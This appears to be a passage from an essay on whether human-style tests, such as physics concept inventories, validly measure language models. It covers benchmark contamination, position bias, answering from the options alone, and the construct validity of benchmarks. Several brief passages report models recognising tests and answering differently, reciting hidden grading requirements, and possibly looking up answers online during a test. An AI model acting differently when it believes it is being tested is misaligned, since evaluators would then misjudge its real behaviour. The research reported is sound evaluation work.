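On OpenBookQA, the adjustment lowered ERNIE's score from 98.6% to 14.2%, which is below chance. But only 14.6% of the questions were not recited, so ERNIE must have answered about 97% of those correctly. Either it knew the material, or it had also memorised questions that the strict matching missed. A fairer ranking would compare the four models on questions that none of them recited.

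Rewritten questions help estimate how much a score depends on the original test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also tested two models on 89 programming tasks and on versions with changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the originals and 62.5% on the changed versions, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changed tasks may simply be harder, and the similar drops in both models don't rule this out. The comparison needs a model that could not have seen the originals. If that model scored equally well on both versions, the other models' drops would be much stronger evidence of familiarity with the original tasks.

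A private test set avoids this problem if it is chosen at random, since the public and private questions should then be equally hard. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical benchmark, published 30% of its cases and kept 70% private. Its authors also built two systems to exploit the public cases, one of which received those cases with the experts' recommendations in its prompt. Both systems were almost perfect on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the evaluated models showed this pattern.

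The two contaminated systems show that the check can detect a large leak, but a model that had memorised only a few of the public cases would have a much smaller gap. The comparison also misses leaks that affect both parts equally, such as training on the source documents. Private questions can also become less private with use, because testing a closed model requires sending them to the company that runs it.

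New questions protect against contamination for a limited time. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) used questions that stayed off the public web until publication, and warns that a benchmark may become partly contaminated within months. It also compared models whose training ended at different times. A model whose training ended before the questions were written can't have learned them directly. Later models may score higher because they are better rather than because they saw the questions, so the comparison needs a second set of questions that no model could have seen.

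Another method, designed for multiple choice, hides one of the options and asks the model to supply it. A model that has memorised the question may reproduce the missing option word for word. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tried this on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which guessed far fewer options from newly generated questions than from existing benchmarks. But some options can be guessed by a model that has never seen the question. If the visible options are 10, 20 and 30, then 40 is an obvious guess. The difference could therefore be partly due to more predictable options in the existing benchmarks.

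Agreement with wrong answer keys can also suggest that a model has seen the questions, because a model that works out its own answers is unlikely to reproduce the keys' mistakes. Land and Bikel found a reward model, which scores other models' answers during training, that agreed with apparently wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. This was on a benchmark that tests which answer people prefer. Contamination could explain the result, but so could developers adjusting the model to do well on that benchmark, and Land and Bikel note that the answers alone can't distinguish the two.

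None of these methods detects an answer found during the test. A model with web access may look up the benchmark, even if the benchmark was published after the model's training ended. A benchmark's developers can't rule this out in advance when other people run the test, so Angulo and colleagues want evaluators to report it separately for every run.

### Effort and recognising a test

A test score also reflects how hard the examinee tried. Students may make little effort on a concept inventory that doesn't count towards their grade. A model's effort depends partly on a setting for how long it reasons, so it is easier to control than a student's, provided that the laboratory uses and reports the same setting each time.

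The remaining worry is that a model might recognise a test and answer differently as a result. Models can recognise some individual benchmarks. After answering one MMLU algebra question, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next three in their original order. In another experiment in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Kimi-K3.1-Pro was asked to list its instructions for a task that involved harmonising a melody. It gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden grading program checked, although the task had not mentioned any. When solving tasks normally, it stated such hidden requirements on 9 of 63, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. These counts are approximate because an automatic judge made them.

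This is evidence of memory for particular tests. A model might also recognise from the style of an unfamiliar test that it is being tested, since few ordinary users ask questions with four lettered options. Angulo and colleagues list such awareness as a separate threat to measurement, because it changes the model's behaviour without giving it any answers.

A model's recognition that it is being tested affects its score only if it changes the answers. A laboratory could check this by putting the same problems into messages that look like ordinary requests. Because rewording alone changes many answers, the laboratory would also need a second rewording that still looks like a test. Only a consistent difference between the two reworded versions would suggest that recognition matters. Students nearly always know that they are taking a test, so their scores also measure performance under test conditions,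 which may differ from how they would reason about a collision they saw on the street.

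## Do a model's wrong answers mean what a student's do?

When a truck and a car collide, they push on each other equally hard. A student who answers on the Force Concept Inventory (FCI) that the truck pushes harder probably believes it, and a teacher can plan a lesson around that belief.

This inference holds only if the student read the question as the developers meant it, took the right information from any picture, reasoned from some idea about forces and chose the option that fits that idea. If the student misread the diagram, or picked C because the last two answers were B, the choice isn't evidence of how they think about forces. Developers interview students partly to rule this out. A model can fail at steps that students usually manage, and it can reach right answers by routes that students rarely use.

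### A relativity test that was not online

*Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 267 first-year physics students on the Classical Relativity Concept Inventory, which has 21 questions about how motion looks from moving and accelerating viewpoints. Physicists at the University of Trento had developed the inventory using interviews, expert review and pilot runs. Neither the questions nor the answer key had appeared online, so contamination is unlikely. The students took the test in Italian after a course on the subject.

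The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, all available in December 2025. Each received every question 30 times as a screenshot of the English translation, with instructions to describe the picture, work through the physics and then give a letter. For each of the 1,890 answers, the researchers recorded whether the description was accurate, whether the physics was right and whether the letter followed from the reasoning. Two researchers independently coded the same 180 answers and disagreed on two, and one person coded the rest.

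Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and GPT-5.2 73%, compared with 62% for the students. Tufino and colleagues switched off GPT-5.2's reasoning because they wanted the same temperature for all three models, and OpenAI's interface doesn't let users set the temperature while reasoning is on. The Gemini models reasoned by default, so the 73% is not a fair measure of GPT-5.2. When the researchers repeated the test with reasoning on, GPT-5.2 averaged 85% to 86%.

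With reasoning off, GPT-5.2 made mistakes on 11 questions. The table covers the seven where its most common wrong option drew more than 20% of its answers. It gives the most common wrong option for each model and for the students, with the share of all answers that went to it:

| Question | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | A, 3% | D, 23% | A, 15% |
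| 4 | C, 7% | C, 40% | C, 100% | B, 9% |
| 15 | none | none | E, 93% | A, 30% |
| 16 | D, 27% | D, 43% | A, 70% | C, 24% |
| 17 | none | none | B, 40% | A, 27% |
| 20 | B, 3% | B, 87% | B, 47% | A, 42% |
| 21 | none | none | D, 57% | A, 10% |

On all seven questions, the students' most common wrong answer was different from GPT-5.2's. On the other four it was the same, but GPT-5.2 usually answered those questions correctly. On questions 4 and 20, all three models had the same most common wrong answer.

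In question 4, a drone flies at right angles to a moving boat, and students are asked how fast it appears to move from the boat. It always appears to move faster than its own speed. If the drone flies at 10 metres per second and the boat travels at 5, for example, the drone appears to move at 11.2. About 84% of students got this right, but GPT-5.2 answered all 30 times that the speed can't be determined without numbers. GPT-5.2 described the drone as flying partly in the boat's direction, and its answer is correct for that arrangement, whereas a teacher would conclude that a student who gave the same answer can't combine velocities. At an angle of 45 degrees, the drone could appear slower or faster than its own speed, moving at 7.4 metres per second from this boat and at 14.7 from a boat travelling at 20.

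Most of the models' failures, and all of Flash's, began with a misread picture. The models also sometimes misread a picture and still answered correctly. On question 15, Flash misdescribed the picture in 23 of its 30 answers and Pro in 25, but both chose the right option every time.

### One translated word

Question 1 asks about acceleration in a frame of reference fixed to a moving body. The English translation first used "comoving" for the Italian phrase *solidale al corpo*. In an earlier version of the paper, Tufino and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 failed the question in 29 of 30 attempts with that wording, although 87% of students had answered it correctly. The model often took "comoving" to mean a frame that only matches the body's velocity for an instant. When the researchers changed the word to "attached", its accuracy rose from 3% to 80%. Both Gemini models were right every time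 with either word.

The averages above use the new wording. With the original word, GPT-5.2 would have averaged about 70% instead of 73%, and a distractor analysis would have attributed its errors to a misconception about acceleration, when they came mostly from how it interpreted that one word.

### What reasoning repaired

Switching reasoning on raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on question 17, about a pendulum in free fall, from 60% to 100%. The model had described the picture correctly but got the physics wrong. On question 4, its accuracy stayed near zero. Tufino and colleagues conclude that reasoning fixes faulty physics but can't make up for a misread picture. However, accuracy rose from 7% to 90% on question 15, where they had also blamed misread pictures for most of the errors. Perhaps a model that reasons for longer sometimes goes back and corrects its description.

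Tufino and colleagues also report that the models concentrated their errors on one distractor while the students spread theirs out. Part of this contrast comes from comparing 30 repeated answers from one model with single answers from 267 students. Individual students are also more consistent than a class, since those in Montreal repeated the same wrong option 57% of the time. In addition, the statistical test for concentration uses the spread of all answers, including correct ones, so a model that is nearly always right will look concentrated however its errors are distributed. The difference in the distractors they chose most often is better evidence that the models' errors have different causes from the students', though it rests on seven questions and mainly on one model with its reasoning off.

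The scores are already dated. Google withdrew the tested version of Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026, less than four months after its release, and both companies now offer newer models.

### Pictures, text and student misconceptions

An earlier and much larger study also found that pictures were the main difficulty. Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*, gave GPT-4o screenshots of 54 concept inventories, together covering 35 languages, and submitted each one three times. The model correctly answered 81% of the text-only questions and 79% of the questions with a picture it didn't need, so the mere presence of a picture did little harm. It correctly answered only 49% of the questions with a picture it did need. Those questions may also be harder in other ways, because nobody tested them with the pictures replaced by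 descriptions.

GPT-4o also tended to repeat its mistakes. When exactly two of its three answers to a question were wrong, they were the same wrong option 66% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices among four distractors. When questions were translated, it correctly answered only 18% of those it had got wrong all three times in English, compared with 82% of those it had got right all three times. This consistency shows that the errors have a cause, but it doesn't show that the cause is the kind of misconception a student would have.

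Later models varied widely on questions with pictures. *Multimodal large language models and physics visual tasks* (Polverini and Gregorcic, 2025) tested 15 models on 102 inventory questions, all but two of which required reading a picture. Scores ranged from 21% to 76%.

The first studies of chatbots on the FCI suggested otherwise. Wheeler and Scherr, cited by Tufino and colleagues, observed that a chatbot's wrong answers often mirrored common student misconceptions. The two findings are compatible. Human writing contains many claims that the truck pushes harder, and a model trained on it may reproduce that idea when a question is put in words. The training text has far fewer examples of people misjudging the direction of a drone in a drawing. The early chatbots were also worse at physics, and as models make fewer of the mistakes that students make, unusual mistakes will make up a larger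 share of their errors. To check this explanation, researchers would have to compare models and students on text-only questions that aren't easy for either group.

### Favouring a position

Multiple choice also allows a model to choose an option for reasons unrelated to its content. One is a preference for a letter or a position in the list. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured this by moving the correct answer to A on every MMLU question, then to B, C and D, and comparing the four scores. The table shows the gap in points between the best and the worst position:

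| Model | Immediate answer | Immediate answer after five solved examples | Step-by-step answer | Step-by-step answer, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased. The smallest model was the most biased, but the trend is unclear above 32 billion parameters, and GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese. Reasoning reduced bias more reliably than size did. Asking for a step-by-step answer reduced the gap for most models in English, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had almost no gap when it reasoned at length.

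A model's preference for one answer position can make its accuracy depend heavily on where the correct answers are placed, without changing its published score. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and chooses D on all the other questions. It scores 100% if the correct answer is always D and 60% if it is never D, a gap of 40 points. On a benchmark that spreads its correct answers evenly over four positions, it scores 60 + 40 × 0.25, or 70%, the same as if it guessed at random on the questions it doesn't know. But a distractor analysis of this model would be worthless, because each of its wrong answers is whichever distractor is at D. Anyone who wants to interpret a model's wrong answers therefore has to shuffle the options and check whether the model's choices follow the content or the position.

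Position bias is hard to detect in very accurate models. *Bits or permutations* (2026) cites an experiment by Tamba, who tried every order of the options on four models and could detect the bias only when a model's accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. Above that, too few uncertain questions remained. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight reasoning models on the admission test for American law schools and found that shuffling the options made no meaningful difference, even on a test from after the models' training data ended. High accuracy may partly explain this result, since six of the eight models scored at least 92% on that test.

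### Answering without the question

A model can also pick an answer by reading only the options. Researchers test for this by hiding the question and asking the model to choose anyway.

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) uses 11,990 questions from a Ukrainian examination for judges. One asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and its options include "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Even without seeing the question, someone who knows the civil code can recognise the first as legal language and the second as a distortion of it.

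Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 38% of the questions correctly from the options alone, compared with 25% by chance. Ovcharov showed Haiku each set of options in eight random orders and removed the questions it got right in at least five of them. Haiku scored 20% on the 8,128 questions that remained, but GPT-5.6 still answered 51.5% of them correctly from the options alone.

A score above 25% can also come from a position preference, so Ovcharov calculates what each model would score if it ignored the content but chose each letter just as often. The calculation multiplies the model's share of answers at each letter by the share of correct answers at that letter, then adds the results. Llama 3.1 8B chose A 92% of the time, and A was correct in 29% of the remaining questions. Its expected score was 28.7%, and its actual score was 29.2%. GPT-5.6 beat its expected score by 26.5 points, Gemini 3.1 Pro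 by 24.0, GPT-5.4 by 10.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 8.1. No other held-out model beat its expected score by more than 3.1 points.

Ovcharov confirmed this for three models by placing the correct option at A, B, C and D in turn on 400 questions. A model that ignores content is right at each position as often as it picks that position, so its four scores must add up to 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores ranged from 12% at A to 65% at D and added up to 143%, so it strongly preferred D but also had some success in reading the options. GPT-5.6 had almost no position preference, and its scores added up to 201%.

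The models' memory of the published questions doesn't seem to explain the result. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced a hidden distractor almost word for word in 8.6% of cases, but it was no better at answering those questions without seeing the question text. The form of the options matters more. On another law test, whose options were references such as "i and iii", models scored at chance without the question, because such options have no content to judge.

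Models can use knowledge and reasoning, not just shallow cues, to answer multiple-choice items without seeing the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, hid the questions of three benchmarks from 12 models, and all of them did better than chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The models' written reasoning showed some shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but more often they recalled facts, eliminated options that were false regardless of the question, or guessed what the question was. On ARC, the guessed question matched the original in meaning 83% of the time when the model then answered correctly, but only 9% of the time when it answered wrongly.

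Students with partial knowledge use some of these methods too, especially elimination. Ovcharov didn't test people, so we don't know how well a lawyer would do without the questions. For a benchmark, the more important problem is how to interpret a correct answer. *BenchMarker* (2026) found that models scored much higher on questions they could also answer from the options alone. That doesn't prove the options gave the answers away, since a model that knows a subject well will do better both with and without the question.

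### Taking the options away

The most direct way to prevent these shortcuts is to remove the options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question, then tested it on new examples. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the extra distractors in MMLU-Pro, which may differ in style from the correct answers. The experiment shows what a model could learn from the options, but not how ordinary models use them. Before this training, the same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

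Chandak and colleagues then asked models to answer in their own words and had a second model compare each answer with the correct one. They kept only questions that have a single answer and make sense without options, which removed more than half. On the remaining 126 questions from GPQA Diamond, scores fell by more than 20% compared with multiple choice, and the best models reached about 60%. Some models with downloadable weights fell several places in the ranking, and some commercial chat models rose.

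Guessing accounts for part of that fall. A model that can produce 60% of the answers itself and guesses blindly among four options on the rest would score 70% on multiple choice. Options also help in legitimate ways, for example when a calculation gives a result that isn't listed and the model, like a student, looks for its mistake. Guessing alone would shrink the gaps between models but wouldn't change their order, so the new ranking suggests that models differ in how much the options help them.

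### The Potemkin argument

These findings concern particular ways of reaching an answer. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally about what tests designed for humans can show when a model takes them.

Nobody can check every use of a concept, so examiners check a few. With people this works because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will give a wrong definition and also write wrong haikus, so one question can expose the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues put this formally:

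1. An interpretation of a concept is a function that labels every relevant piece of text, such as a definition or an example, as valid or invalid. One interpretation, *c*, is correct.
2. *H* is the set of interpretations that people can have, and *M* is the set that models can have.
3. A keystone is a minimal set of questions such that any interpretation in *H* that agrees with *c* on all of them is *c*. A person who passes therefore understands the concept.
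4. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with *c* on the whole keystone but differs from *c* somewhere else. The name comes from the fake villages said to have been built to impress a Russian empress.

If *M* equals *H*, a keystone is as good a test for models as for people. But a keystone works for models as long as no wrong interpretation in *M* passes it, even if models' misunderstandings are entirely unlike people's. Mancoridis and colleagues' conclusion that human tests are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts as people do is therefore stronger than the definitions imply. GPT-5.2's reading of the drone picture was unlike a typical student's, but it led to a wrong answer, so the model got no undeserved credit. The problem is misunderstandings that the test misses, and only experiments can show how common those are.

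### Right definitions, wrong uses

In their main experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to decide whether examples fitted a concept, write their own examples, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and afterwards recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

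After giving a correct definition, models failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They also misjudged about 28% of the examples they were asked to judge. Mancoridis and colleagues published this last rate as 0.55 because they doubled it so that 1 would mean guessing.

No group of people took the same tasks, so we can't tell whether this is specific to models. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of failures they think nobody who understood the concept would make. Many of the examples are convincing, but people can also recite memorised phrases, as students did in the interviews for the quantum survey. Reciting a correct definition is therefore weak evidence of understanding even for people, and real examinations require more than that.

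Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated this and added correct judgements of examples to the keystone. Models that passed this longer test did only slightly better on ten further examples. But if understanding requires getting all ten right, the standard is severe, because a model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

In a second experiment, each model that answered an MMLU question correctly wrote five related questions, answered them, and graded the answers in a separate conversation. It also graded answers it had deliberately made slightly wrong. The grade differed from the expected one in about 31% of cases, which is again doubled to give the published rate of 0.62. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model that misunderstands a concept may also approve its own wrong answers. But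 the bound holds only if every disagreement is due to a misunderstanding, and some could come from arithmetic slips or from answers that were meant to be wrong but came out right.

### Is prediction enough?

Someone choosing between models could argue that a medical benchmark is useful if models with higher scores also make fewer mistakes in medical work, whatever causes those mistakes. Mancoridis and colleagues concede part of this argument, namely that a model that gets 95% on a random sample of examination questions should get about 95% on another sample from the same source.

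The disagreement is about what a score shows about performance on other tasks. For students, decades of experience connect exam results with what people can do later, and because people think in similar ways, there is reason to expect that connection to hold. Anyone who uses benchmark scores to predict what models can do has to establish the connection separately for models and recheck it as they change. It can't be taken for granted even between closely related tasks. When Chandak and colleagues removed the answer options from the same questions, the ranking of models changed. The Potemkin argument is therefore a strong one against relying on evidence from students, but it doesn't rule out a benchmark supported by evidence from models.

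Prediction can justify using a model's total score, but not treating its wrong answers as evidence of misconceptions. For example, more lessons on relative velocity would not have helped GPT-5.2 with the drone question.

### Can written reasoning replace interviews?

Models can easily write out their reasoning, so researchers can read it for every answer instead of interviewing a few dozen volunteers. This reasoning may even be better evidence than a student's later explanation, because a model produces its answer from the text so far, so reasoning written before the answer can directly influence it. When Ku switched off the reasoning of two leading models, their accuracy on the law test fell by up to 8 points.

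The reasoning a model writes may still not contain the real cause of its answer. Balepur and colleagues ran three checks on the reasoning in their blind tests. Models mostly kept the same answer when they reasoned first, GPT-5 correctly identified the chosen option from the reasoning more than 90% of the time, and the reasoning mentioned clues the researchers had planted, such as duplicated options. A model would also pass the second check if it had invented a justification for a choice it was going to make anyway. The third check is more informative, though it covers only planted clues. Balepur and colleagues call the reasoning "soft evidence", which seems right.

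Sometimes a model's written reasoning contradicts its answer. In one answer on the relativity test, GPT-5.2 wrote that an apple falling outside an accelerating train would appear to move in a straight line, then chose a parabola. Asking for reasoning may also change the answer, as it can in student interviews. Tufino and colleagues note that asking for a description of the picture first could have carried an early mistake forward or prevented one, but they didn't try other prompts.

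Outsiders can't read the full reasoning of many leading models. Of the eight models that Ku tested, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned only summaries of their reasoning, while the five with downloadable weights returned all of it. A summary may leave out the part where the model compared two options.

But researchers can change one detail of a question and ask a model again without it remembering the first attempt, which they can't do with a student. Balepur and colleagues did this with a question about which object best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. With the question hidden, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine, reasoning that the other objects belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model switched to the glass bottle, which was wrong.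 The switch supported the cause that the model's reasoning had suggested, just as changing "comoving" to "attached" did for GPT-5.2.

Researchers could use the same method to settle the drone question. They would state in words that the drone flies at right angles to the boat and check whether GPT-5.2 then answers correctly. They would also need a control version with an equally long but irrelevant sentence, and many repetitions of each version, because almost any change to a prompt alters some answers.

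## Does a reliable benchmark measure what its name says?

The Force Concept Inventory (FCI) is named for a single concept, and its reliability coefficients are high. A high coefficient shows only that a test measures something consistently. Three years after the inventory appeared, Huffman and Heller (1995) questioned whether it measures an understanding of force in *What does the force concept inventory actually measure?*

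The FCI's developers had sorted the questions into six parts of Newtonian theory, including Newton's third law and the kinds of force. If students learned the theory in those parts, a student who got one third-law question right would tend to get the others right too. Huffman and Heller looked for groups of questions that students tended to get right together. They found two in a sample of 145 high-school students and only one in a sample of 750 university students, according to *Multi-Dimensional Item Response Theory and the Force Concept Inventory* (Stewart, Zabriskie and colleagues, 2018). Huffman and Heller concluded that the questions were only loosely related, and warned teachers against assuming that the FCI measures a "force concept".

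### How factor analysis groups questions

Factor analysis models the correlations among many questions as the effect of a few hidden variables, called factors. A question's loading measures how strongly it reflects a factor. If there is only one factor, the correlation between two questions is the product of their loadings, so questions with loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 correlate at 0.4.

Huffman and Heller used a closely related method, principal component analysis. For example, suppose a test has two questions on Newton's third law and two on kinds of force. Questions on the same topic correlate at 0.6, and questions on different topics correlate at 0.2. Rescaling the scores so that each question has a variance of 1 makes the total variance 4.

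1. The sum of all four scores, suitably scaled, has a variance of 1 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2, or 2.0. Overall performance therefore accounts for half of the variance.
2. The difference between the two topics has a variance of 1 + 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2, or 1.2, which is 30%.
3. The difference between the two questions within a topic has a variance of 1 − 0.6, or 0.4. Each topic contributes one such difference, and each accounts for 10%.

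An analyst who keeps only factors that explain at least 20% of the variance will report two factors. If questions on different topics correlated at 0.5 instead of 0.2, the first two factors would explain 65% and 15% of the variance, and the same analyst would report only one.

The number of factors therefore depends on the cutoff as well as on the students. Huffman and Heller required each new factor to explain at least another 5% to 10% of the variance. Later researchers used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. They found five factors in a sample of 2,150 students. In another sample of 427, they found five factors before the course and six after it.

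### Do confused students give correlated answers?

Hestenes and Halloun (1995), in *Interpreting the Force Concept Inventory*, replied that the six parts describe Newton's theory and were never meant to describe the minds of students who haven't learned it. Such students have loosely connected and sometimes contradictory ideas, and they sometimes pick a right answer for a wrong reason, so their right answers need not fall into groups that match the six parts. Hestenes and Halloun suggested testing physics professors to find out whether the questions measure one concept, and guaranteed that every question would then correlate almost perfectly with every other.

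That guarantee can't be right, because professors would answer nearly everything correctly, and a correlation needs some variation. The two critics ran into this problem later in the dispute, in Heller and Huffman (1995), *Interpreting the force concept inventory*, when they looked at 103 university students who had scored above 85%. Of the 300 correlations they could compute, only 22 were above 0.19. They could not compute another 106, because those pairs included one of four questions that everyone had answered correctly. Heller and Huffman took this as evidence that even high scorers lack a coherent concept of force.

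In *The search for conceptual coherence in FCI data*, Halloun and Hestenes answered with an invented class of 500 students and two questions. If one student misses both questions and everyone else gets both right, the correlation between the questions is 1. If instead one student misses only the first question and another misses only the second, the correlation is −0.002. In both cases, the class makes two mistakes and nearly everyone understands the physics.

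The 85% cutoff also lowers the correlations in that group, however well the students understand force. The original test had 29 questions, so a student who scored above 85% missed at most four, and one who missed a given question could miss fewer of the others. Heller and Huffman's result for high scorers is therefore weak evidence of incoherence.

Their first result is harder to dismiss, but it is less damaging than it sounds, because loosely related questions can still add up to a very consistent total. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a 30-question test reaches a reliability of 0.90 when the average correlation between its questions is only 0.23. Hestenes and Halloun's defence has a gap too. They assumed that most of the students were not yet Newtonian thinkers, but Huffman and Heller's article did not report the students' scores, as the physicist Dewey Dykstra pointed out in a post to a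 physics mailing list.

Studies with larger samples haven't confirmed the six parts. Stewart and colleagues analysed the answers 4,716 students gave after their course and found nine factors. Many of these came from the layout of the test, because questions about the same described situation tended to group together, and so did pairs of similar questions. Without those layout factors, six remained, but they had little to do with the structure of Newtonian mechanics. *How many factors underly cognitive mechanics?* (Hartshorne, Gutierrez and Li, 2025) combined 121 questions from five mechanics inventories and found four factors with no obvious meaning. However, its 463 participants averaged only 29%, so many of their right answers were probably guesses.

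The method itself may also produce some factors. *Full Information Item Factor Analysis of the FCI*, a conference abstract, warns that ordinary factor analysis of right-or-wrong answers produces false "difficulty factors". *The Flight Physics Concept Inventory* (2025) does not use factor analysis because most of the inventory's questions involve more than one concept.

The two sides of the 1995 dispute gave similar advice about using the test. Huffman and Heller said teachers should not split the score into the six parts, and Hestenes and Halloun said the score is most informative as a whole. *Exploring the Structure of Misconceptions in the Force Concept Inventory* (2019) supports both, since it reports that studies fairly consistently find that one factor explains most of the variance.

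### Two tests for a name

Comparing a benchmark with others is one way to investigate whether it measures what its name says. Campbell and Fiske proposed two conditions in 1959. Tests of the same concept should agree with each other (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other concepts (discriminant validity). For example, two reading tests should rank pupils more similarly than a reading test and an arithmetic test do.

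Psychologists normally compare a new test with one they already trust. No benchmark has that status, so Desai and colleagues compared whole groups of benchmarks. They gave benchmarks with similar stated aims the same label, such as "reasoning", "knowledge" or "bias". They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 on capabilities and 39 on safety. They dropped four benchmarks on which the models hardly differed and the four whose rankings had disagreed with HELM's. For each pair of the remaining 48, they measured how similarly the two benchmarks ranked the models.

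Capability benchmarks with the same label usually agreed, but safety benchmarks with the same label often did not. For refusal of harmful requests, detection of unsafe content and bias, many correlations between such benchmarks were close to zero or negative. A laboratory could therefore look good or bad on "bias" depending on which benchmark it reported. A concept like bias may have several aspects that aren't correlated, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that these benchmarks are badly made.

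The capability benchmarks mostly failed the other condition, that benchmarks with the same label should agree more with each other than with benchmarks that have different labels. Rankings on a reasoning benchmark agreed about as well with rankings on a knowledge benchmark as with rankings on another reasoning benchmark. Summarization was the only capability label whose benchmarks produced rankings distinct from the rest.

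Desai and colleagues checked this with the answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted Rasch curves twice, once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They had held back a fifth of the answers and measured how well each version predicted them. The measure, AUC, is the chance that the curves give a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. The table shows how much separate abilities improved it:

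| Pair of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two on knowledge | 0.002 |
| One on knowledge, one on reasoning | 0.011 |
| Two on reasoning | 0.016 |
| Two on over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Two on refusal | 0.021 |
| One on refusal, one on over-refusal | 0.062 |

Two reasoning benchmarks differed from each other slightly more than a reasoning benchmark differed from a knowledge benchmark. If reasoning and knowledge were clearly different abilities, the second row would have the largest gain of the first three.

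Desai and colleagues present over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) as a success for their method because it came out as distinct from refusal. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so good scores on one kind of benchmark go with bad scores on the other. A single shared ability can't describe such a pair unless one set of scores is reversed first. The large gain in the last row therefore doesn't rule out a single trait, caution, that raises scores on one benchmark and lowers them on the other.

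The method can also cast doubt on whether a single benchmark measures what its name says. One question in BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The text doesn't say, so the correct option is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might name the man, but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The difference in correlation was 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model.

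### The format may matter more than the concept

Stewart and colleagues found that questions on the FCI grouped together partly because of how the test presents them. Desai and colleagues found a similar effect between benchmarks. Two benchmarks of bias against women should agree if that bias is a single trait, but a benchmark's gender results agreed better with its own race results than with another benchmark's gender results.

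They also compared three ways of answering and scoring: multiple choice, free answers matched against a key, and free answers graded by a language model. A regression predicted the correlation between two benchmarks from whether they shared a concept and whether they shared a format. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept, so format was about twice as strong a predictor.

This comparison covers only benchmarks on reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and it provides more evidence about grading by language models than about multiple choice. When Desai and colleagues distinguished only between benchmarks graded by a language model and all the others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and sharing a concept no longer helped. Multiple-choice benchmarks and benchmarks that match free answers against a key did not form clearly separate groups. However, one multiple-choice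 refusal benchmark ranked models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like the refusal benchmarks with free answers.

### One general ability behind many names

Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability, which could raise a model's results on every benchmark. There is plenty of evidence for such an effect. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that 19 sets of questions shared, and larger models tended to score higher on it. Adjusting for model size reduced the average correlation between the sets from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some, but not most, of the agreement.

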